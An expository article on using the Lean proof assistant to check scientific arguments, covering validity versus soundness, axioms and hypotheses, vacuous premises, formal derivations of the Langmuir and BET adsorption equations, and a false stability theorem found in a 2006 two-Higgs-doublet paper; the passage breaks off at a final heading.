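# Machine-Checked Reasoning from Untrusted Premises in Science and Policy

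## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or Idris, is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and which checks every step of the proofs. Formalizing an argument means rewriting it in a language that such a program can check. Mathematicians have done this for decades, including for the well-known four-colour theorem and Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Physicists, economists and others have since begun to formalize arguments about the world. These arguments start from premises, which are assumed without proof, such as that gas molecules do not attract one another or that bidders at an auction know what the goods are worth to them. A proof assistant can certify that a conclusion follows from such premises but not that the premises are true, a difficulty that pure mathematics mostly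 avoids.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians call this the distinction between validity and soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true.

A proof assistant checks whether an argument is valid, not whether its premises are true. If all metals sink in water and sodium is a metal, then it follows that sodium sinks in water. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false because sodium floats. The error is in the first premise, and checking the logic will not find it. If iron replaces sodium, the conclusion is true but still rests on the same false premise, so a true conclusion does not show that an argument's premises are true.

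### How the checking works

In Lean, the system used in most recent machine-checked work in physics, every object has a type. Writing `m : ℝ` declares that `m` is a real number. Statements are also types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type, so `h : 0 < m` declares that `h` is a proof that `m` is positive. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has its declared type, the same kind of routine check that a compiler does for ordinary programs.

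Hardly anyone writes large proofs this way by hand. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) explains that users instead give commands called tactics, which apply known results, simplify expressions or split a goal into smaller ones, and eventually produce the proof object. A separate part of the program, the kernel, then checks that object. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) puts the size of Lean's kernel at a few thousand lines of code. The design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a system of the late 1970s. According to *50 years of proof assistants*, its programmers used their programming language's type system to ensure that theorems could be derived only from axioms or earlier theorems by the rules of inference.

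So nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. The kernel does the same check whether the proof came from a mathematician, a search program, or an AI system with a record of making things up. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Krippendorf and colleagues put at 13 million lines. No referee will read a proof that long, and none needs to in order to know whether it is correct.

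Kernels have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, according to the notes to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Seven weeks later, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) closed three more ways to prove a false theorem, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after work with the company's internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input, so an honest author would not trigger them by accident. The developers advise more caution with proofs of unknown origin, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For such proofs they recommend a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the statement, and the other party supplies the proof. The tool then checks that the statement and all its definitions are unchanged, that the proof uses no forbidden axioms,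 and, in its strictest mode, that several independently written kernels accept it. An attacker could have exploited the July bug even against comparator. For an argument in physics or economics, though, these risks look remote compared with the more ordinary risk that the person who wrote the statement got it wrong.

### A small example: kinetic energy

Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the method with a particle moving along a line. They begin by defining what "particle" is to mean:

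```lean
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The first two entries are numbers. The third, `mass_pos`, is a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Nobody can construct a `Particle` without supplying such a proof, so the premise of positive mass comes along with every particle. Kinetic energy then gets its schoolbook definition, ½*mv*²:

```lean
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
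  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

(The word `noncomputable` marks a formula that Lean will use in proofs but will not compile into a running program.) The theorem is that this quantity is never negative:

```lean
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ kineticEnergy p
```

Its proof takes three commands. The first replaces the name `kineticEnergy` with its formula. The second brings in the fact that the mass is positive. The third, a tactic called `positivity`, combines that fact with two others, that ½ is positive and that the square of a real number is never negative. The kernel checks the resulting proof, after which anyone can use the theorem without repeating the derivation.

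Without the premise `mass_pos`, the theorem would be false, because a particle of mass −2 and velocity 1 would have kinetic energy −1. A correct kernel would therefore reject any attempted proof. The weaker premise that mass is nonnegative would have been enough, since the theorem also holds for a mass of zero.

### Three questions about a checked result

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions about a result like this one, only the first of which can be answered mechanically: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement matches what the physicist meant to argue, and whether the assumptions suit the system to which someone wants to apply the result.

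For the kinetic-energy theorem, the answer to the first question is yes, which settles it. To answer the second, someone has to read the definition of `Particle` and decide whether the argument was about something with a mass and a velocity but no charge or spin. The answer to the third depends on where the theorem is used. The definition works very well for a thrown ball, but for an electron at nine tenths of the speed of light, ½*mv*² gives less than a third of its relativistic kinetic energy. The theorem still holds, since ½*mv*² is not negative, but it is no longer a theorem about the electron's kinetic energy.

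In logical terms, the first question is about validity, and the third is about whether the premises are true, or at least suitable for the case at hand. The second has no counterpart in the old definitions. It arises because someone has translated the argument into a formal language, and the translation can be wrong. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the original claim.

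A formal statement can fail in crude ways to match the claim it is supposed to express. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can very easily write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it, although it is not the Riemann hypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The guide therefore says that verification must include an expert confirming that the formal statement matches the claim. Mathematicians get a good deal of help with this from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. It held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems in September 2026, and its maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures against the originals.

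Formalizing an argument is harder outside mathematics. Krippendorf and colleagues observe that physics papers often run definitions, assumptions, calculation and interpretation together, omit steps, and use approximations without specifying when they apply. Whoever formalizes such a paper has to decide what it claims before proving anything. They also describe an easily missed failure in which a theorem is named after a physical law, but its proof only unfolds a definition that already contains the law. For example, someone who defines force as mass times acceleration can "prove" Newton's second law in one line without deriving anything.

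An author can partly guard against a wrong definition by proving that it has the properties it ought to have, such as the right symmetries and the right values in known special cases, much as a programmer writes tests. Each such lemma makes an error in the definition less likely, though none of them shows that the definition is right. An AI system can retry a failed proof because the failure produces an error message, but an unfaithful definition compiles without one. Accordingly, Krippendorf and colleagues find AI weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs.

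### Hypotheses and axioms

A premise can enter a formal development in two ways. In outline:

```lean
theorem result (h : Premise) : Conclusion
axiom premise_holds : Premise
```

The first line makes the premise a hypothesis, a condition written into the theorem's statement. The author then proves that if the premise holds, so does the conclusion. The second line declares the premise true, without proof, for everything after it.

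The second way is dangerous when people combine axioms written for different purposes. Suppose one contributor to a physics library declares as an axiom that every particle has positive mass, and another, who works on light, declares that photons are particles of mass zero. Each axiom is reasonable for its author's purpose, but together they imply that a photon's mass is both zero and greater than zero. A contradiction like this lets you prove any statement, such as that kinetic energy is always negative. Let A be a statement that is both true and false. Since A is true, "A or kinetic energy is always negative" is true. Since A is also false, the second half must be true, and the kernel would accept this as a proof that kinetic energy is always negative.

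The chapter on *Axioms* in the Lean manual gives a two-line example in which an axiom asserts a falsehood and a theorem then uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and an inconsistency may not be obvious. The chapter's second example is a principle that computer scientists validly apply to some programming languages, that a function that works on lists of every type cannot behave differently from one type to another. Declaring this principle as an axiom in Lean leads to a contradiction, because Lean's classical logic makes it possible to define a function that does behave differently.

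Incompatible hypotheses do less harm than incompatible axioms. A theorem that assumes the same photon has both positive and zero mass is true but applies to nothing, and the theorems around it are unaffected. For this reason, Krippendorf and colleagues discourage using the `axiom` command for physical assumptions. They also point out that a theorem with explicit hypotheses applies to any model that satisfies them.

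In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. A finished mathematical proof should depend on at most three, all standard parts of Lean's logic. Any other axiom on the list is either an assumption somebody added or a sign of a gap in the proof.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on, but not the theorem's hypotheses. In Dean Young's forum thread *What lean can't do* (2022), Yakov Pechersky demonstrated this with a lemma that takes 1 = 2 as a hypothesis and concludes that 3 = 4. Lean correctly accepts the lemma, and the command reports no axioms. To see what a theorem assumes, a reviewer has to read its statement and every definition the statement depends on, since definitions can contain premises. The statement of the kinetic-energy theorem, for example, does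 not mention positive mass, because that premise is in the definition of `Particle`.

Douglas uses "trusted base" to mean everything one must believe in order to believe a result. The printed list is part of that base, but it leaves out the scientific premises if the author entered them as hypotheses.

### Premises that assume nothing

Reading a hypothesis is not the same as seeing what it amounts to. Suppose that an argument assumes a measured value to be close to its ideal value, and the author writes:

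```lean
def NearlyIdeal (measured ideal : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ error : ℝ, measured = ideal + error
```

The premise is that the measured value equals the ideal value plus some error. Any two numbers satisfy this, although it sounds right. If the measured value is 1,000 and the ideal value is 1, the error is 999. The premise is therefore vacuous and does not express the intended assumption. The repair is to require that the error be no larger than a bound fixed in advance.

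The kernel accepts a theorem that takes `NearlyIdeal` as a hypothesis, but the theorem would hold just as well without it, so it cannot show what follows from being nearly ideal. The kernel also accepts theorems with such a condition in the conclusion, which is worse. A theorem that a certain process is nearly ideal would then establish nothing about the process, despite the reassuring name.

Douglas repeatedly ran into vacuous premises while formalizing a celebrated argument in quantum field theory, and came away with a test that reviewers in other fields could use. When a premise contains "there exists", the reviewer asks whether someone could construct the required object from the very thing the premise was supposed to constrain. In the example above someone could, because the error is just the difference between the two numbers. Pechersky's 1 = 2 has the opposite fault, because nothing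 can satisfy it. A reviewer can test for that fault by looking for one case in which all the hypotheses hold together.

### What is left for the reviewer

The main reason to check derivations by machine is to save reviewers' time. An AI system can produce in minutes a derivation that takes an expert days to check, and Krippendorf and colleagues expect mechanical checking to free physicists for questions of interpretation. Formalization has also already exposed a faulty stability condition in a widely cited 2006 paper on Higgs physics. Douglas argues that once the premises are explicit and named, justifying them becomes a finite task that others can inspect, rather than "a diffuse act of faith".

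Somebody still has to read the definitions, however, and they are written in a language that few physicists or economists know. Krippendorf and colleagues report that code that compiles breeds overconfidence, that people feel little pressure to read a proof that was produced quickly, and that the time an author saves often becomes extra work for reviewers and maintainers. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile probably depends on how much of an argument's risk lay in the derivation, which differs a great deal between a calculation in particle physics and a recommendation on climate policy. The question in each case is therefore what a reviewer still has to judge once a machine has certified the derivation, and whether that is less than before.

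## Gas adsorption: a textbook derivation from idealized premises

When a gas meets a solid, some of its molecules stick to the surface, a process called adsorption. Chemists use it to measure the surface area of porous solids, which matters for catalysts and for materials that store gas. Two classic theories relate the amount of adsorbed gas to the pressure. Irving Langmuir's 1918 theory assumes that the molecules form a single layer. The 1938 theory of Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller, known as BET, allows them to form many layers. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) presents both derivations in Lean. The derivations are short and old, so there was little risk of a serious error in them, but their premises are idealizations that chemists know to be false of many materials.

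### Langmuir's single layer

Picture the surface as a fixed number of sites, each with room for one molecule. Let *p* be the pressure and θ the fraction of sites that hold a molecule. Molecules land at a rate *k*₁*p*(1 − θ), since doubling either the pressure or the number of empty sites doubles the landings. They leave at a rate *k*₂θ. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

*k*₁*p*(1 − θ) = *k*₂θ

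Collecting the terms in θ gives *k*₁*p* = (*k*₂ + *k*₁*p*)θ. Dividing by the bracket, and writing *K* for *k*₁/*k*₂, gives the Langmuir equation:

θ = *Kp*/(1 + *Kp*)

If *K* is 0.5 per bar and the pressure is 6 bar, then *Kp* = 3 and the gas fills three quarters of the sites. Doubling the pressure to 12 bar raises this only to six sevenths, because few empty sites remain.

Even four lines of algebra leave room for mistakes. In the manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues first submitted, one equation in the derivation divided the number of occupied sites by the number of empty sites instead of the total number of sites, which gives 3 instead of ¾ in the example above. A reader of the preprint noticed the mistake, which the authors and peer reviewers had missed. Lean would have rejected the same mistake in the proof, but this one was in the ordinary text.

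### What the Lean theorem assumes

The theorem counts sites instead of using fractions. With *S* for the concentration of empty sites and *A* for that of occupied ones, θ is *A*/(*S* + *A*). In the notation used above, the compact version of the theorem reads:

```lean
theorem langmuir (p k₁ k₂ A S : ℝ)
  (equilibrium : k₁ * p * S = k₂ * A)
  (hS : S ≠ 0) (hk₂ : k₂ ≠ 0) :
  A / (S + A) = (k₁ / k₂) * p / (1 + (k₁ / k₂) * p)
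```

A longer version in the same paper has nine hypotheses: the two rate formulas, their equality, the site balance, the definitions of *K* and θ, and three conditions requiring certain quantities to be nonzero. The compact version includes the formulas and definitions without listing them as separate hypotheses, so the number of hypotheses is a poor measure of how much a theorem assumes.

Textbooks usually omit the non-zero conditions. If *k*₂ were zero, molecules would never leave and *K* would be undefined. If *S* were zero, *A* would also be zero at equilibrium, and θ would be 0/0. No chemist would apply the equation to a surface without sites, so stating the conditions changes nothing in practice.

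The conditions are also weaker than a chemist might expect, since they don't require the rate constants to be positive. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, and requires a proof that a quantity is non-zero only when someone cancels it. If *Kp* is −1, both denominators in the theorem are zero and it reduces to 0 = 0, which is true. This is harmless, but a similar convention led Bobbin and colleagues to make a mistake when they formalized the equations of motion. They first expressed "this function is constant" as "its derivative is zero". Lean also assigns a derivative of zero wherever a function has none, so a function that jumps from one value to another would have counted as constant. They fixed the definition by requiring the functions to be differentiable.

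The theorem's hypotheses omit the premises that a chemist would dispute. Langmuir's theory assumes that the sites are equivalent and independent of each other, so a molecule sticks to a site equally well whether or not the neighbouring sites are occupied. Ansys' *Langmuir-Hinshelwood and Eley-Rideal Reactions*, a page from a simulation-software manual, also states the independence premise. The two premises are the reason for using the same *K* at every pressure. The theorem concerns one pressure at a time, so it remains true even if *k*₁ and *k*₂ change from one pressure to the next. But if *K* may change, the Langmuir equation fits any data, because setting *K* = θ/(*p*(1 − θ)) satisfies it for any θ between 0 and 1. Douglas's test for vacuous premises checks for this fault.

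The equation can make predictions only if the same *K* holds at all pressures. The same paper handles this point carefully for Boyle's law, which states that pressure times volume is a constant *k* for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature. In the formal version, there is a *k* such that every state of the gas satisfies the law. Reversing the order, so that every state has some *k*, would allow a different constant for each state. A reader of the Langmuir theorem has to supply the assumption that *K* is the same at all pressures.

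### BET's layers

In BET theory, molecules can land on other molecules. Let *s*₀ be the area of bare surface and *s*ᵢ the area under stacks exactly *i* molecules high. The theory sets

*s*ᵢ = *C* *x*ⁱ *s*₀ for *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

where *x* is proportional to the pressure and the constant *C* reflects how much more strongly the surface holds the first layer than that layer holds the next. Each further layer multiplies the area by the same *x*, because the theory assumes that all layers above the first bind with equal energy. The total area *A* and the total volume *V* of adsorbed gas are then infinite sums:

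*A* = *s*₀(1 + *C*(*x* + *x*² + *x*³ + …))

*V* = *V*₀*Cs*₀(*x* + 2*x*² + 3*x*³ + …)

Here *V*₀ is the volume of gas that covers one unit of area one molecule deep. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the sum in the first line equals *x*/(1 − *x*) and the one in the second equals *x*/(1 − *x*)². Dividing *V* by *AV*₀ gives the average number of layers:

*V*/(*AV*₀) = *Cx*/((1 − *x*)(1 − *x* + *Cx*))

With *C* = 100 and *x* = 0.2, the average is about 1.2 layers.

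If *x* is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and both sums are infinite, but the final formula still returns a number. With *C* = 100 and *x* = 2, it gives about −1 layers. The Lean theorem therefore has the hypotheses 0 < *x* and *x* < 1. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a later project of the same group, reports that the 1938 derivation lacks this convergence condition. The omission probably misled nobody, because *x* turns out to be the pressure divided by the saturation pressure *p*₀, at which the gas condenses into a liquid. The condition only limits the theory to pressures below *p*₀.

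Identifying *x* with *p*/*p*₀ caused more trouble. Here *x* = *C*_L *p*, where *C*_L is a constant. Brunauer, Emmett and Teller reasoned that the adsorbed volume becomes infinite at the saturation pressure and their formula becomes infinite at *p* = 1/*C*_L, so the two pressures must be the same. Bobbin and colleagues point out that this argument works only if *C* is at least 1. With a smaller *C*, the formula becomes infinite at two positive pressures, for example at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 when *C* = 0.5. The sums diverge at the higher pressure, so the missing convergence condition would also have excluded it.

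Even so, they could not prove the step in Lean with the library available at the time. They proved that the volume grows without limit as the pressure approaches 1/*C*_L from below, and then took *p*₀ = 1/*C*_L as a hypothesis of the final theorem. The formal version therefore assumes a step that the 1938 paper had argued for. Stating the assumption is more honest than leaving a gap, but it gives a reviewer one more premise to judge.

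The 2022 code also uses Lean 3's `constant` command, which is the `axiom` command under another name, to declare *C*_L, two other constants, and the facts that they are positive. These declarations cannot introduce a contradiction, because positive numbers exist. But the theorems then concern one fixed, unspecified set of constants. The version in *LeanBET* holds for any BET system, which a chemist needs in order to apply it to a particular gas and surface.

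### Real surfaces

When one of the group described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". Bobbin and colleagues agree, and claim only to have verified the logic. Brunauer, Emmett and Teller had relatively open surfaces in mind, such as those of metal catalysts, silica gel and charcoal. *How Reproducible Are Surface Areas Calculated from the BET Equation?* (Osterrieth, Rampersad and colleagues, 2021) reports that chemists now apply the equation to materials with several types of pore or with flexible frameworks. In these materials, the isotherm, the curve of adsorbed gas against pressure at a fixed temperature, can rise in steps that the model does not predict. The model also assumes that molecules can stack without limit, but a pore three molecules wide has no room for this.

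To measure an area, a chemist rearranges the equation into a straight line. With *x* for the relative pressure *p*/*p*₀, *n* for the amount adsorbed and *n*ₘ for the amount that would cover the surface exactly once,

*x*/(*n*(1 − *x*)) = 1/(*n*ₘ*C*) + ((*C* − 1)/(*n*ₘ*C*)) *x*

The intercept and slope of the line add up to 1/*n*ₘ. The surface area is the number of molecules in *n*ₘ times the area that one molecule covers, which is by convention 0.162 square nanometres for nitrogen. A solid that needs 10 millimoles of nitrogen per gram for one complete layer has a surface area of about 976 square metres per gram.

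Sometimes the data contradict the model. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, advises fitting the line at relative pressures between 0.05 and 0.30. *Surface Area Estimation*, which proposes replacing the BET model, reports a good straight line in this range for Portland cement. For zeolites, minerals full of tiny pores, fits within the range gave negative intercepts, which are impossible in the theory because *n*ₘ and *C* are both positive.

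Valid derivations can also yield conflicting surface areas. *ActMOF* (2026) includes measurements of CAU-23, a porous crystalline framework. From the same data points, the BET equation gave 1,173 square metres per gram and the Langmuir equation gave 1,371, about 17% more. Lean certifies the derivation of both equations, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the material.

### Why chemists use the equation anyway

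The BET area has been an ISO standard since 1995, and much of its value comes from giving chemists a common measure. *Powering precision* reports that one laboratory's seven measurements of a battery material averaged 0.487 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 0.014. All seven used almost the same fitting range. Such agreement lets chemists compare samples, though it does not show that the area is right.

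The yardstick works only if people fit the line in the same way. The usual safeguard is a set of checks called the Rouquerol criteria, which a fitting range has to meet:

- The quantity *n*(1 − *x*) never decreases as the pressure rises.
- *C* and *n*ₘ are positive.
- The pressure at which the adsorbed amount equals *n*ₘ lies inside the range.
- That pressure agrees to within 20% with 1/(√*C* + 1), the value that the BET equation predicts.

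Osterrieth and colleagues sent the same 18 isotherms to 60 laboratories and asked them to calculate the areas as they saw fit. For every isotherm, the highest and lowest answers differed by at least 300 square metres per gram. For one very porous framework, NU-1104, the answers ranged from 1,757 to 9,341, although 90% of the groups reported using the criteria. Their program, BETSI, tried every possible range, and the areas that met the criteria for NU-1104 differed by only 235. So most of the disagreement came from people misapplying the criteria. The rest arose because more than one range can meet them. BETSI selects the ranges that reach the highest pressure, and then the one among them with the smallest error on the last criterion. This rule makes the answer unique, but it cannot show that the sites are identical or the energies equal.

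Ugwuanyi and colleagues rebuilt BETSI in Lean and proved, among other things, that their program checks every range and that any result it returns meets the criteria. Their version matched the original to machine precision on 18 of 19 isotherms and differed by 0.03% on the other, which they could not explain. An earlier version had satisfied the specifications but disagreed with BETSI because it joined data points with straight lines, where BETSI uses smooth curves. Only the comparison with BETSI's results exposed this. Unlike the 1938 algebra, the step formalized here is one where people do make mistakes.

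### Checking dimensions

Some premises are wrong in form, such as one that equates a length with a time. In *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Jones and colleagues built a way to catch such errors. They define a dimension as a function that assigns an exponent to each base dimension. Velocity, for example, assigns 1 to length, −1 to time and 0 to everything else. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, while adding two quantities of the same dimension leaves the dimension unchanged.

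Lean accepts the sum of a length and a time as an expression. The definition gives the sum some dimension but does not determine which, so a user who needs the result to be a length cannot prove that it is. The paper's main example is the Lennard-Jones formula for the energy between two molecules a distance *r* apart, for which the group had already verified code. The formula subtracts the sixth power of σ/*r* from its twelfth power, where σ is a fixed length. If a user substitutes a temperature for *r*, Lean still accepts the expression. The error appears only when someone tries to prove that the result is an energy, or uses the theorem about the force between the molecules, which assumes that *r* is a length.

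For the Langmuir equation, such a check would catch an inverted definition of *K*, *k*₂/*k*₁, because *Kp* would then have units of pressure squared and could not be added to 1. It would not catch the slip in the submitted manuscript, because occupied sites divided by empty sites and occupied sites divided by all sites are both pure numbers.

A dimension check also doesn't show whether a definition has the wrong name. The thermodynamics part of the 2022 paper defines a system as adiabatic if its energy stays constant. Physicists use the word for a process without heat exchange, in which the energy can change, as it does when a piston compresses air in an insulated cylinder. The paper's proof of Boyle's law does not use this definition, but a later proof could use it and still pass the dimension check. Nor does the check show whether BET is right to assume that every layer above the first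 binds with the energy of liquefaction, because it would still pass if that energy were doubled.

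## The two-Higgs-doublet model: a false theorem in a widely cited paper

Formalization has exposed a faulty derivation in particle physics, whereas the adsorption theories had safe derivations but doubtful premises. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues published *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, which became a standard reference. Joseph Tooby-Smith, of the University of Bath, later set out to formalize its results in Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean. This was meant to be a "tick-box exercise", because the paper was mathematical and the literature gave no hint of a mistake. But the 2006 paper's main theorem on stability turned out to be false, as Tooby-Smith (2026) recounts in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*.

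### What "stable" means

Elementary particles such as electrons get their masses by interacting with the Higgs field. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, the field's value at each point in space is a pair of complex numbers, called a doublet. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second doublet. Physicists study it partly because supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model, needs at least two doublets.

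The potential *V* is the energy the field has because of its value. It is stable if it never falls below some fixed number, however large the field becomes. If *V* could fall without limit, the theory would have no state of lowest energy, and therefore no vacuum.

With one doublet Φ, stability is easy to check. Writing *x* for |Φ|², which is never negative, the potential is

*V* = μ*x* + λ*x*²

If λ is positive, the squared term dominates when *x* is large, so *V* has a lowest value. When μ is negative, that value is −μ²/(4λ). For example, with μ = −2 and λ = 1, *V* never falls below −1.

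With two doublets, the general potential has 14 real parameters instead of two. Maniatis and colleagues simplified the problem by writing *V* in terms of four real numbers. One of them, *K*₀ = |Φ₁|² + |Φ₂|², measures the overall size of the fields. The other three form a vector **k**, which describes how the doublets compare with each other:

*k*₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)/*K*₀

*k*₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)/*K*₀

*k*₃ = (|Φ₁|² − |Φ₂|²)/*K*₀

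Here Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product of the doublets. The vector **k** is never longer than 1, and every vector of that length or less occurs for some pair of doublets. The potential becomes

*V* = *K*₀ *J*₂(**k**) + *K*₀² *J*₄(**k**), with |**k**| ≤ 1

where *J*₂ comes from the terms that are quadratic in the fields and *J*₄ from the quartic ones. For any fixed **k**, this is the one-doublet problem again, with *J*₂(**k**) in place of μ and *J*₄(**k**) in place of λ.

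### Condition C

The 2006 paper then gave a test for stability, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C. For every **k** with |**k**| ≤ 1, it requires that

*J*₄(**k**) > 0, or *J*₄(**k**) = 0 and *J*₂(**k**) ≥ 0

Maniatis and colleagues called this condition necessary and sufficient. They reasoned that it is equivalent to *V* being nonnegative as *K*₀ goes to infinity, in every direction **k**. This is true of each direction taken alone, so in each direction *V* has a floor, a number below which it never falls. But stability requires a single floor for all directions, and Condition C allows the floor to drop without limit from one direction to the next. The order of "there is" and "for every" matters here, as it did for the constant in Boyle's law.

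### The counterexample

Tooby-Smith found a potential for which the floors do sink without limit. It has

*J*₂(**k**) = *k*₂ and *J*₄(**k**) = (1 − *k*₁)²

Condition C holds. The square is never negative, and it is zero only when *k*₁ = 1. In that case *k*₂ must be 0, because **k** has length at most 1, so *J*₂ is also 0, which the condition permits.

Now approach that point along the edge of the allowed region, by taking **k** = (cos *t*, −sin *t*, 0) with a small positive *t*. Then *J*₂ = −sin *t* and *J*₄ = (1 − cos *t*)². By the one-doublet formula, the lowest value of *V* in this direction is

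−*J*₂²/(4*J*₄) = −sin² *t*/(4(1 − cos *t*)²)

which is close to −1/*t*² when *t* is small.

| *t* | *J*₂ | *J*₄ | *K*₀ at the lowest point | Lowest *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.21 | 2 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −0.0998 | 0.000025 | 2,000 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0000000025 | 2,000,000 | −10,000 |

As *t* shrinks, *J*₄ approaches zero much faster than *J*₂, so the quartic term takes over only at larger and larger fields, after *V* has fallen further. *V* therefore has a lower bound along each direction, but no single lower bound holds for all directions.

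The instability is also easy to confirm from the fields themselves. In terms of the doublets, the potential is

*V* = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴

Let Φ₁ = (*r*, 0) and Φ₂ = (*r* − *i*, 0), where *r* is a positive number. The doublets always differ by a vector of length 1, so the last term is 1. The inner product is *r*² − *ir*, so *V* = 1 − 2*r*, which falls without limit as *r* grows.

Lean checked that this counterexample satisfies condition C and is unstable, but did not produce it. Any attempt to prove that condition C implies stability gets stuck, because the proof would have to supply the common floor and there isn't one. But people also get stuck on true theorems, so Tooby-Smith needed a specific potential to show that the claim was false.

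Tooby-Smith did not formalize the last step, from condition C to the paper's Theorem 1, which turns the condition into a recipe for testing at most ten numbers. That step can be checked by hand. For the counterexample, the original recipe involves testing two numbers, 0 and 2. Testing 0 gives the borderline result that is classified in the theorem as "marginal stability", and testing 2 raises no problem.

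The theorem would be true if "marginal stability" were just another name for condition C, but a physicist could then no longer use it to determine whether the energy has a lower bound. Lean cannot establish which meaning Maniatis and colleagues intended, but they settled the question in a revised version, where they refer to "the error in the original version" and thank Tooby-Smith for pointing out the missing condition.

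### The corrected condition

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that a potential is stable exactly when there is a number *c* ≥ 0 such that, for every **k** with |**k**| ≤ 1,

*J*₄(**k**) ≥ 0, and if *J*₂(**k**) < 0 then *J*₂(**k**)² ≤ 4*c* *J*₄(**k**)

The second part means that *V* stays at or above −*c* in every direction, with the same *c* for all of them. In the counterexample, no *c* is large enough for every direction. The direction with *t* = 0.1 requires *c* to be at least 99.8, and the one with *t* = 0.01 requires about 10,000.

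The revised paper adds an equivalent requirement for the borderline cases. The correction makes the theorem less convenient because physicists can no longer decide these cases with its recipe and have to look for a suitable *c* separately. Tooby-Smith believes it is an open question whether a simpler condition exists.

### Where the formal version starts

Physlib was formed by merging PhysLean, a general physics library, with Lean-QuantumInfo, a library for quantum information. Its contributors start with a particular model, as a physics paper does, and prove what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. Krippendorf and colleagues explain that someone can later connect such a result to a more fundamental theory by deriving the model from that theory.

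Tooby-Smith's paper makes the starting point visible by labelling each of its 30 pieces of Lean code as an "input" or a "result". Only five are inputs: the pair of doublets, the list of parameters, the formula for *V*, the meaning of "stable", and the parameter values of the counterexample. The definition of stability is short:

```lean
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
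```

In words, there is a real number *c* such that, for every pair of doublets, the potential is at least *c*. If the two quantifiers were swapped, every potential would satisfy the definition, because *c* could be the value of the potential at each pair.

The 25 results include definitions, such as those of *J*₂ and *J*₄. Readers have less reason to worry about these two, because Tooby-Smith proved that the potential is stable exactly when *K*₀*J*₂ + *K*₀²*J*₄ has a common floor. A wrong sign in either formula would probably have made this theorem unprovable.

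All five inputs are definitions, and none is a claim about nature. The model predicts five Higgs particles, and physicists have found at most one of them, the Higgs boson discovered in 2012. The proof does not depend on whether the others exist. The theorem also concerns only the classical potential, and Maniatis and colleagues point out that quantum corrections generally change the conditions for stability.

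### How much depended on the theorem

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work. The 2006 paper was right about potentials for which *J*₄ is positive everywhere, which are stable, and about those for which *J*₄ is zero in some directions but *J*₂ is positive in all of those directions. The error affects only the marginal case, in which *J*₄ is never negative and *J*₂ and *J*₄ are both zero in some direction. Such potentials lie on the boundary between stable and unstable ones, so a physicist who picks parameters at random will almost never hit one. Adding 0.001 to the counterexample's *J*₄ makes the potential stable.

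A symmetry can place a model exactly on the boundary. In the simplest supersymmetric model, *J*₄ is zero in some directions, but Maniatis and colleagues relied there on *J*₂ being positive, so their analysis of the model still holds.

Many physicists avoid the problem by requiring the quartic terms to be positive. Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (2026) do so in *Assessing boundedness from below in the ℤ₂ × ℤ₂-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*. Citing Tooby-Smith, they remark that the weaker condition "may be tricky" to check. Their choice is safe but excludes some stable potentials. Tooby-Smith also doubts that the error has any major effect on the 2006 paper's other results, such as those on particle masses. These are an expert's expectations, not the results of a survey of the papers that cite the theorem.

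Tooby-Smith wrote the Lean code without extensive use of AI, and considers this an extra guarantee that the formal statements mean what they should. "Guarantee" seems too strong, since people also write wrong definitions, as the chemists did when they first formalized "constant". The 2006 authors' agreement is better evidence, as is a counterexample that can be checked by hand.

### A gap that people found first

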